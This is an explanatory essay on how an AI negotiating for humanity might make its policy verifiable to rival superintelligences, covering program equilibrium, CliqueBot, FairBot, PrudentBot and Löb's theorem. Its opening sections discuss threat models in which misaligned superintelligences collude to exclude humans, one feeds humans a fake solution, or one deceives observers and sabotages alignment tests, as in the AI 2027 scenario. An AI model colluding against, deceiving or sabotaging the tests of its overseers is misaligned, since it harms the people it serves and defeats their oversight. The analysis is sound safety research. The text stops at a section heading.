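# Making the policy of an AI that represents humans verifiable to rival superintelligences

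## Why superintelligences might shut humans out, and what a representative would have to show

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. Much of the writing on the risks of advanced AI is about a world with several of them, built by different developers and pursuing different goals. These systems could fight over resources or reach agreements, and a number of writers expect them to reach agreements that exclude humans. Each party would need to predict what the others will do by examining their programs, and humans can neither examine a superintelligence that way nor offer a program of their own. One suggested remedy is to have an AI that shares human goals negotiate for them. The other parties would then have to decide whether they can predict what that AI will do.

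### The case for exclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 34, he claims that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, for instance because humans cannot reason reliably about the superintelligences' code. If twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, he writes, the natural outcome would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

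That is closer to an assertion than an argument, but item 35 supplies some of the mechanism. There Yudkowsky argues against the hope of keeping AIs in check by having them police one another. Suppose an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks designs from an AI that secretly wants staples. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. The offer works only if the checker can verify the commitment and make its own decision depend on it. Yudkowsky notes in passing that human-level minds can't meet this condition. He thinks probability distributions over each other's code would be enough for the parties, without exact copies.

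Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) at odds with humanity could ally against it, even though they are probably at odds with each other too. Humans therefore might not be able to play them off against each other. One of his arguments concerns code inspection. He suggests that a superintelligence could work out how to write down its own goals exactly, even if it began as an unreadable array of numbers. Several superintelligences could then build a joint successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals, and each could check that its own share was included. Humans could not sign such a treaty because, in the situation Ruthenis considers, they have not learned to specify their own values, so they could not tell from the successor's code whether it contained those values. One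 of the AIs could teach them how, but every extra signatory leaves less for the others, and a superintelligence could instead give humans a fake solution that they had no means of detecting.

Ruthenis says in a footnote that he knows this argument less well than its companion, which doesn't involve code. In the companion argument, good reasoners converge on similar methods, so each superintelligence can predict the others by consulting its own reasoning, while humans reason too differently to predict them or be predicted by them. He finds both arguments plausible but thinks neither is necessary. He also gives a common-sense version about who gets to talk to whom, in which a pre-industrial tribe tries to set two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, but they meet more often and understand each other's hints. By the tribe's next audience,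 they are already using its secret offer to bargain with each other.

These versions need different solutions. If slow communication were the only problem, any AI negotiator that communicated at machine speed would solve it. The code-inspection argument is harder to answer because the other parties would have to be able to inspect the negotiator.

The best reply in the comments under Ruthenis's post accuses him of attacking a strawman. The commenter argues that AIs with arbitrary goals are as opposed to each other as they are to humans, whereas AIs partly aligned with humans have humanity in common and would naturally form a coalition around it. The rest might then band together out of convenience, as the Axis powers did. Ruthenis replied that plenty of people hold the position he attacked, but conceded that it was not the strongest argument of its kind. The two also disagreed about colonial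 history. The commenter pointed out that colonisers mostly raced one another, and that the choice of ally seems to have mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off, and the commenter did not claim that they generally had.

The historical cases are too loose a comparison to settle much. The coalition reply is better than the analogy that came with it, and it changes who might take part in negotiations. But verification would still be a problem, because partly aligned AIs would have to recognise one another and rely on one another's conduct.

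Another commenter objected that deployed software typically handles one short request and then forgets it. A superintelligence run this way might spend one moment on the next five minutes of a patient's intensive care and another on the stability of a building. It would not know who was asking or have time to make pacts. This is a reasonable point about AIs that humans still run as such services, but it has little force against systems that keep memories and pursue long projects, which are the ones that could make pacts.

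### Sending an AI instead

The coalition reply already puts AIs on the human side, and the proposal to send a representative makes one of them a negotiator. A representative is an AI that acts for humanity in dealings with rivals. A rival is a superintelligence that has other goals and must decide whether to rely on the representative.

The proposal assumes that the representative exists, that its goals match those of the humans it acts for, that it is about as capable as the rivals, and that its side controls enough to be worth dealing with. Yudkowsky would accept almost none of these assumptions. In item 24 he distinguishes an AI that wants exactly what humans would want on reflection from one that doesn't but lets humans correct it, and argues that neither is workable on a first try.

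Even if we grant the assumptions, they remove only half of the argument for excluding humans. Humans could not read the rivals, but a representative on a par with the rivals can read them about as well as they read each other. The assumptions don't guarantee that the rivals can read the representative, because its good intentions are internal and the rivals see it only from the outside.

Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed fictional forecasts, show what such a negotiation might look like. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, an aligned American system called Safer-4 bargains with a misaligned Chinese one, DeepCent-2. Neither trusts the other, so they divide the resources of space and leave enforcement to a jointly designed AI on chips that can run nothing else. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an aligned system called Elara-3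 negotiates with two misaligned ones and secures 25% of space for the United States and its allies. The other two take 50% and 25%.

In that second story, the misaligned pair would probably lose an open conflict, but they hold out for the larger share because they know that Elara-3 dreads the casualties and is as risk-averse as the humans it represents. So a representative's good goals can weaken its bargaining position once the other side knows them. Enforcement is also slow and disruptive. The new chips take nearly a year to make, and the parties shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months.

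These two stories are evidence only of what some informed people find plausible. In both, the parties trust a new machine that all sides helped to design, rather than having a rival read the representative and rely on what it finds. That choice is telling, because relying on the representative directly would take less effort if it were possible.

### Code, weights, policy and goals

Source code is the set of instructions that a programmer writes and a computer carries out. A patient reader can often trace what ordinary software will do from its source code. The source code of a current AI system, by contrast, is fairly short and mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. An automatic training process produces these numbers, called weights, and there can be many billions of them. The weights determine nearly everything distinctive about the system's behaviour.

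Yudkowsky complains in item 25 about "giant inscrutable matrices" because anyone who has the file can print the weights, but that doesn't reveal whether the system was planning to kill its makers. When writers describe AIs of this type reading each other's code, they must mean understanding the weights. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligences will be able to do this.

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action for every input it may receive. A thermostat's policy might be to heat below 19 degrees and otherwise stay off. Programs with different code can have the same policy, and swapping a program's weights can change its policy. An agent's track record shows only part of its policy, because it covers only the situations that have come up so far. The situation a rival cares about, in which the agent has a single chance to cheat that rival out of half a galaxy, may never have come up.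 Yudkowsky adds in item 31 that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive whoever is watching, so a long run of good conduct is weak evidence of how the agent would act when it has that chance.

Some policies are conditional, meaning that the action depends on what the other side's program will do. An example is "Cooperate if the other will cooperate, otherwise defect."

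Alignment is the match between an AI's goals and those of the humans it acts for. An AI's policy is what it does, and the same goals can lead to very different policies, depending on what the AI believes and what it can do without being caught or punished.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model for agreements without an enforcer is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two parties each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating might mean keeping to an agreed border, and defecting might mean grabbing territory beyond it. In each cell below, the representative's payoff comes first.

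| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Representative cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Representative defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers measure how good an outcome is by each party's own lights, so the rival's 2 may consist entirely of paperclips.

If the rival cooperates, the representative gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the rival defects, the representative gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting yields exactly 1 more in both cases, so in game theory terms it dominates. This holds even if the representative is unsure what the rival will do. If the rival cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating yields an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 and defecting yields 3*p*, so the gap is still 1. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

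An aligned representative has this problem too, because its payoffs are humanity's, and humanity gets 3 when it exploits the rival but only 2 when it deals fairly. The table assumes that a deal can create gains, since mutual cooperation yields 4 in total and mutual defection yields nothing. Two parties with exactly opposed interests would have no reason to negotiate.

But the dominance argument holds the rival's choice fixed while varying the representative's, and this fails if either side can condition its action on the other's program. If the representative adopts the conditional policy above and the rival knows it, the rival can no longer get 3. It gets 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it cooperates. This is the basic idea behind program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player gains by changing only its own program.

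### What the rival has to find out

Everything in that happy ending hangs on the words "let the rival know it". They cover three separate questions:

- What will this program do, given the situation and given the rival's own program?
- Is the program that the representative has shown the one that is actually running?
- Will it still be in force when the time comes to act?

Solving one of these problems doesn't help with the others. A rival might have a perfect copy of the representative's weights, know it is genuine, and still be unable to predict what they will produce. It might fully understand a clear program while a different one makes the representative's decisions. Or it might understand the program that is actually running, carry out its side of a bargain, and then find that the humans in charge have ordered an update.

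The rival can have reason to cooperate without being certain of any of the three answers. Let *t* be the probability it assigns to all three being favourable, and suppose that the representative defects if any of them is not. Cooperating is worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*) = 3*t* − 1 to the rival. Defecting is worth 0, because an honest conditional policy and a cheat would both defect in return. The rival should therefore cooperate if *t* is above one third. If the three answers are independent, 70% confidence in each is just enough.

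That figure is lenient only because the table assigns a small loss to a cooperator who is exploited. If that loss rises from 1 to 100 and the other payoffs stay the same, *t* has to exceed 100/102, or about 98%, which requires roughly 99.3% on each question. A superintelligence that could permanently lose its share of the universe is presumably closer to the second case.

None of the three questions is about whether the representative's goals are good. A rival could have conclusive proof that the representative is devoted to human welfare and still not know whether it was about to receive 2 or −1, because that devotion gives the representative an obvious motive to cheat a rival whose goal is to make paperclips. *AI 2027* keeps these two issues separate. In June 2028 of the scenario, American diplomats try to convince China that DeepCent-2 is misaligned. China refuses to give them access to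 the weights, but runs a series of American-designed tests in its own datacenters. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that it may have sabotaged the tests, since it has in effect been running security there, and the two sides don't resolve the argument. A month later, DeepCent-2 admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned, and the two AIs still reach a deal.

The Chinese leadership needed to know DeepCent-2's goals because it was handing DeepCent-2 power with few conditions, whereas Safer-4 needed to know only that the terms would hold. The representative's goals might still matter to a rival because they help it predict what the representative will do in situations the agreement does not cover. Whether the rival has to check them for that reason is a further dispute.

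## Games between programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied conditional policies since the 1980s by having computer programs play games on people's behalf. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other programs as input and chooses an action. The actions together determine each player's payoff. The programs are short and everyone can read all of them, so the model leaves out most of the difficulty of reading a real AI. It is still a sensible place to start, because if a representative and its rivals couldn't reach an agreement even in this setting, better tools for reading AIs wouldn't help them.

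### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that the idea of games between programs that read each other dates from about 1984 and that people have reinvented it perhaps three times since. The 1984 version is an unpublished article by the economist R. P. McAfee. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same result without knowing of McAfee's article, and added a note crediting him just before the paper went to print.

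Howard imagines a tournament in which players meet masked opponents but receive each opponent's program as data. If both programs try to simulate their opponent before choosing a move, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Howard's MIRROR program avoids this by comparing programs instead. It cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all other programs. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. With five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect, each defector scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR scores 2 against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each defector, for a total of 13.

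A program can recognise its own text without containing a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard does this by writing a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with that passage in quotation marks. He printed a 37-line version in the programming language BASIC. Later writers call a program of this kind CliqueBot.

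*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) turned the idea into a general theory. It starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In an ordinary game, player *i* receives the payoff *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) when the players choose the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. In the program game, they choose programs *p*₁ to *p*ₙ instead. Program *p*ᵢ reads the other programs and outputs *a*ᵢ, so the programs determine the actions and therefore each player's payoff, *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ). If the programs randomise, *U*ᵢ is the expected payoff.

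In this notation, the list is a program equilibrium if no player *i* could raise *U*ᵢ by changing *p*ᵢ alone, that is, if it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The definition makes sense only if the programs finish running. Tennenholtz guarantees this by using a language without loops, while *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) admits only programs that always halt when they run on one another.

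### Why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium

Suppose the representative and a rival both submit CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match and cooperates, so each side gets 2.

If the representative submits some other program, X, while the rival keeps CliqueBot, the texts no longer match and the rival's program defects. However clever X is, it then gets −1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. If X cooperates with probability *p*, its average payoff is −*p*, which is at most 0. The representative would have received 2 by submitting CliqueBot. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so neither gains by changing its program alone.

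A program can no longer get the payoff of 3, because switching to defection changes its text, and the other program responds to that change before either one acts.

CliqueBot's decision also doesn't depend on what the other side will do, which avoids a problem with many conditional promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both commitments. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by requiring each commitment to respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting action. "Cooperate if the other will cooperate" breaks this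 rule, and it works only with either a proof about the other program, as FairBot uses, or a carefully limited simulation.

### Almost any bargain can be stable

Tennenholtz's main result covers many outcomes besides equal deals. He first defines each player's threat point, or punishment payoff, as the most the player can get when everyone else acts to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the worst the other side can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too, so the punishment payoff is 0. His folk theorem says that players can reach a set of payoffs in some program equilibrium exactly when they can produce those payoffs by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and every player gets at least its punishment payoff.

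The proof uses CliqueBot with a longer list of instructions. All players submit the same program text, which specifies each player's part in the deal and, for each player, how the others should punish that player. Each program compares the other players' texts with its own. It plays its part in the deal if they all match, and its part in the punishment if one player's text differs.

A lopsided deal can also be an equilibrium. Suppose the representative always cooperates and the rival cooperates only 60% of the time. The representative gets 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, an average of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The rival gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, an average of 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4. If either side changes its program to get better terms, the texts stop matching and that side gets at most 0, which is less than it averages under the deal. The rival could demand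 even better terms, because the representative's average stays above 0 until the rival's rate of cooperation falls to one third, at which point the rival averages about 2.67.

The term "folk theorem" comes from repeated games, where a similar result circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. In a repeated game, a player keeps its word because the others can retaliate in later rounds. In a program game, the retaliation happens within the single round, which matters to superintelligences that expect to divide the universe only once.

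Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to deals in which the players coordinate their random choices. In one of their games, two players contest a prize. If one gives way, the other gets 10. If both give way, neither gets anything, and fighting is worth about 2 each. When the players randomise independently, the best equal deal pays only 3⅛ each, because they often both fight or both give way. A shared coin toss to decide who gives way would pay 5 each. They can make such a coin without trusting each other: each secretly picks 1 or 2, and the first player gets the prize if the numbers match and the second if they don't. Either side can make the odds exactly even by picking at random, whatever the other picks. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, coordination of this kind adds nothing, because cooperating always costs 1 and gives the other side 3.)

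These results are proven under their assumptions, but a theorem that allows nearly every bargain can't predict which one the parties will strike, or whether they will strike one at all. As Duclaux and colleagues note, mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game. If both sides submit DefectBot, which always defects, neither can gain by switching to CliqueBot, because the two programs' texts still won't match.

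The theorem doesn't determine which outcome the programs reach, so something else must. One possibility is replicator dynamics, in which programs that earn more become more common. Duclaux and colleagues use this model and find that cooperative programs can win out. It seems a poor guide to a single negotiation among a few superintelligences, which have no population of earlier attempts to learn from. Kalai and colleagues compare their players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think that people who can talk first will probably agree on a contract. This is closer to the representative's position, though it assumes that the others want to sign something with it.

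### One extra space

CliqueBot is nearly useless for recognising a partner that somebody else built. Howard saw immediately that adding a few spaces to one line of his program, and adjusting the stored copy to match, creates a second type that cooperates with itself but defects against the original. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, raise the same problem with two versions of CliqueBot from different communities. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a program that reads "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate", which means the same as CliqueBot but fails its test for identical code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues had earlier judged this test too fragile for practical use.

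Rivals from different developers would already fail to match one another. If an AI's goals are part of its program, as they are in a trained network, a representative built by humans could pass a rival's test only by taking on the rival's goals. An exact copy of a paperclip maximiser, for example, would maximise paperclips and no longer represent anyone.

Looser textual tests have the opposite fault of accepting programs that defect. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, around 2014, in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words but defected.

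Howard suggested two better repairs. Programs could compare only the subroutine that decides how to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Or someone could write two different programs, P and Q, each of which cooperates specifically with the other. Nakayama later generalised Howard's program into one that also cooperates with similar programs, as long as a program can check the similarity. Similarity can't in general mean behaving alike, because no program can decide this for every pair of programs.

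Any of these repairs could admit a representative whose goals and code differ from the rivals'. For example, it might contain a small decision routine that all parties had agreed on and keep its own values in the rest of its program. The rivals would then have to check that the rest of the program leaves the decision to the routine, which is easy in 37 lines of BASIC but hard in a neural network. The parties would also have to agree on the shared text in advance, which Oesterheld considers feasible if they can talk beforehand but very difficult if they write complicated programs separately. Exact matching therefore excludes a human-built representative unless the rivals help to accommodate it.

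### Whether the rivals would want it

Suppose the rivals can read the representative's program and recognise it as a conditional cooperator. Whether they gain by dealing with it depends on the game. The table compares three simple cases with two rivals and one representative.

| | Each rival, if it is shut out | Each rival, if it is admitted | Representative, if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate Prisoner's Dilemmas** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
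| **Cooper and colleagues' game** | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| **Fixed stock of 12 units** | 6 | 4 | 4 |

In all of them, the representative gets 0 if the rivals shut it out.

The separate dilemmas are the hopeful case. The rivals already cooperate with each other and get 2 each, and each also plays its own Prisoner's Dilemma with the representative. A rival that defects against the representative gets 0 from that game, because the representative defects too, while a rival that cooperates gets 2. Cooperating with the representative therefore raises each rival's total from 2 to 4, and neither rival needs the other's permission to do it.

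The rivals could still bind each other to exclude the representative. Each rival's program might cooperate with the other only if the other defects against the representative. A rival that broke this pact would gain 2 from the representative and lose 2 from its fellow rival. Its total would stay at 2, so exclusion is an equilibrium, though only just. If the payoffs in the game between the rivals were doubled, a rival that broke the pact would gain 2 and lose 4, and exclusion would be firmly stable. But the pact leaves both rivals with less than they could have, so rivals that can talk should want to drop it together. If they keep it anyway, they are probably getting something from exclusion that these payoffs leave out, such as the resources that humans would otherwise hold.

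With a fixed stock, the rivals can exclude humans without using punishment. Suppose the two rivals are dividing 12 units, and a division takes effect only if both of their programs name it. Otherwise everyone gets nothing. They could name 6 units each and none for humans, or 4 units each for the rivals and humans. Both divisions are equilibria, because a rival that switches to a different division on its own gets nothing. But both rivals prefer the first, and nothing they might read in the representative's code gives them a reason to give up 2 units each. Ruthenis's worry that every extra signatory leaves less for the others applies here, and it would apply even if humans could read and write code as well as anyone.

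Cooper and colleagues designed a game in which an inclusive deal can be stable against each rival acting alone but fail against both acting together. Each rival can either give 3 to all three players, itself included, or keep 8 for itself. The third player, here the representative, can only move 3 from one rival to the other. If both rivals give, everyone gets 6. If one rival keeps while the other gives, the cheat gets 11. The representative can fine it 3, but that leaves it with 8, which is still more than 6. The cheat's payoff falls to 5 only if the other rival also stops giving. Giving everyone 6 is therefore an equilibrium when the players' programs punish a cheat in both ways at once.

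Cooper and colleagues built this example to test which kinds of program can punish the right player, and they don't discuss exclusion. But their payoffs imply that if both rivals decide to keep, each gets 8 and the representative gets nothing. The representative can't deter them as a pair, because whatever it takes from one goes to the other. Program equilibrium rules out only gains that a player could make by changing its program alone. A stricter standard, strong equilibrium, requires that no group can change its programs together and leave all its members better off. Admitting the representative is a strong equilibrium in the separate dilemmas but not in the other two games.

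If admitting the representative enlarges the stock from 12 units to 12 + *w* and it receives *s*, the rivals together end up with 12 + *w* − *s*, so they gain only if it adds more than it takes. A representative that demands an equal third must therefore add more than 6 units. One that adds 3 can still get in by accepting 2, and under the folk theorem such an unequal deal can be as stable as an equal one. The theorem also sets a minimum for the representative's share. If the representative can hold 3 units whatever the rivals do, no program equilibrium leaves it with less. This protection comes from what the representative controls, and would exist even if nobody could read its program. Above the minimum, the share is open to bargaining, and a rival that can read the lowest offer the representative would accept has little reason to offer more.

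## Cooperation by proof

CliqueBot refuses to cooperate with a representative built by humans because it checks only how a program is written. A rival cares about what the program will do, and it can sometimes prove that from the code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyzes what happens when programs base their choices on such proofs. Yudkowsky is one of the six authors, so the paper gives some idea of what he may mean when he writes about superintelligences reasoning about each other's code.

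Their basic program, FairBot, reads the other program and looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with FairBot. If a proof exists, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express statements about programs because programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and logicians can give every string a number. "Program X cooperates with program Y" then becomes a statement about numbers. FairBot refers to its own code using much the same quotation trick that Howard used.

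FairBot handles simple opponents without trouble. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because that is easy to prove, and it defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot will cooperate.

FairBot is also safe, as long as Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and soundness guarantees that the proof is right, so FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, FairBot never gets −1. The argument assumes nothing about the other side's goals or intelligence, so even a superintelligence can't write a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, provided that the text FairBot reads is the program that actually runs.

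### When FairBot meets FairBot

Two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports giving a version of this puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. Critch and colleagues later gave it to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted defection, most often because they thought the proof would have to contain another proof, and so on forever.

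In fact the FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved this first, in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "Peano Arithmetic has a proof of P" and ⊢ P for the claim that Peano Arithmetic proves P. Löb's theorem is then:

If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true), then it can prove P. A sound system therefore can't prove □P → P for every P, even though everything it proves is true, because it could then prove false statements too. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture. If arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true", then it could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. This limit also makes it difficult for an AI to prove that a successor that reasons as it does is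 reliable.

In the special case of FairBot, where P is "the FairBots cooperate", □P → P holds because the programs act on the proof, so it doesn't depend on any general trust in proofs.

Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two separately written FairBots, so that nothing depends on their being copies. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Peano Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

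1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will, as its code shows.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof of both statements can get a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Since Peano Arithmetic proves line 5, each FairBot has the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

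The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let C be "both programs cooperate", and let Ψ be a sentence equivalent to □Ψ → C, or roughly "if this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → C has a proof too, since it is equivalent to Ψ. There is also a proof of □Ψ, because arithmetic can verify that a given proof is valid. Together these give a proof of C. The programs act on a proof of C, so C is true.

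That reasoning shows that if Ψ has a proof, then C is true. This is what Ψ asserts, so the reasoning is a proof of Ψ, and C follows. The regress people expect doesn't occur, because Ψ refers to its own proof without having to contain a copy of it. Critch and colleagues concede that this may not satisfy anyone's intuition, since Ψ is hard to relate to anything the programs do, and they ask whether someone can find a more illuminating proof.

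The same reasoning can't show that the FairBots defect, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation but has no instruction to defect when it finds a proof of defection.

FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove everything in some common system that is strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme case in which two FairBots cooperate even though one's axioms include the consistency of Peano Arithmetic and the other's include its inconsistency.

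### Taking advantage of the unconditionally kind

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They give the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't, so it can be described as a CooperateBot in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its host. Yet nobody thinks this obliges them to spread the virus.

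Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with PrudentBot and would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

The second test needs stronger axioms. Suppose PrudentBot examines FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that no such proof exists, PrudentBot has to rule out a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic, because a contradictory system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom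 that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it could not cooperate with itself.

Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program's choice depends only on what is provable about the other program's behaviour towards it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. To provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a program of this type must therefore also check how the other program behaves towards a third party.

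This makes PrudentBot the more worrying rival for the representative. If the representative cooperated with everyone out of benevolence, a PrudentBot rival would prove this, defect, and leave humanity with −1. The representative does better if it provably cooperates with cooperators and provably defects against everyone else. A prudent rival will need proof of both, so it will need to know how the representative would behave against DefectBot, even if the two never meet.

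### Searches with a limit

The FairBot and PrudentBot described so far are idealisations that no computer can run, because running them would require knowing whether a proof of any length exists. Critch studied a version of FairBot that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds nothing. He kept the name FairBot, but later papers call this version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

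If the limit *k* is 10 characters, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof doesn't fit. It isn't obvious that any limit is high enough for DupocBot to cooperate with itself, since raising the limit also changes the program that the proof is about.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most *k* characters". If the system proves that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, then it also proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The proof for a particular *k* is mostly a general argument of fixed length, which is then applied to that *k*. Writing *k* in binary takes only about log₂ *k* digits, or 20 for a limit of a million and 30 for a limit of a billion. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and fits within it once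 *k* is large enough.

The two sides can also have different code and different limits on proof length. Critch proved that if each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate, both cooperate once both limits are above some threshold. (Each program is also allowed longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.) A rival might be able to search much further than the representative, but this does no harm as long as the representative can search far enough.

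It is less clear how far the search must go. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the thresholds in their results exist but don't calculate them. They also describe completing such a search as computationally impractical, so they determine mathematically what the programs do instead of running them.

A program that searches for a proof by trying every possible string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the search order doesn't affect the result. As Critch and colleagues point out, two DupocBots that start with the right proof would finish in a fraction of a second. A representative could therefore find the proof itself and send it with its program. The rival could check each step, so it wouldn't have to trust the sender.

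### Giving the benefit of the doubt

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other program will defect. This seems the nicer policy, because CupodBot defects only after proving that the other program will too, and so never exploits anyone.

But two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other. Critch and colleagues prove this by the same argument that makes DupocBots cooperate. CupodBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so a proof of mutual defection would make both bots defect, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. They suggest that institutions should switch from the CupodBot kind of policy to the DupocBot kind before revealing their inner workings. The same advice applies to a representative, whose designers might naturally write a CupodBot kind of policy such as "trust them unless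 we find evidence of bad faith".

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the two types meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The programs look symmetrical, which suggests that they should make opposite choices, but this isn't a proof because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker.

Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem for a proof system of their own. It has one symbol for each action and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. Swapping the symbols therefore turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions in both programs turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, and flips each program's choice. This gives the original match with the two programs in each other's places, so they must have chosen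 differently. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects. With equal limits of any size, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper by Critch and colleagues, which described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". The paper set the program's match with CooperateBot as an exercise, marked it easy, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the program defects against everyone once its limit is large enough. If the program finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. The conditional is therefore self-fulfilling whatever the opponent does. Experts in the subject missed that this program, which is only a few lines long and sounds like a sensible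 precaution against being exploited, is equivalent to DefectBot.

### What the machine-checked version settles

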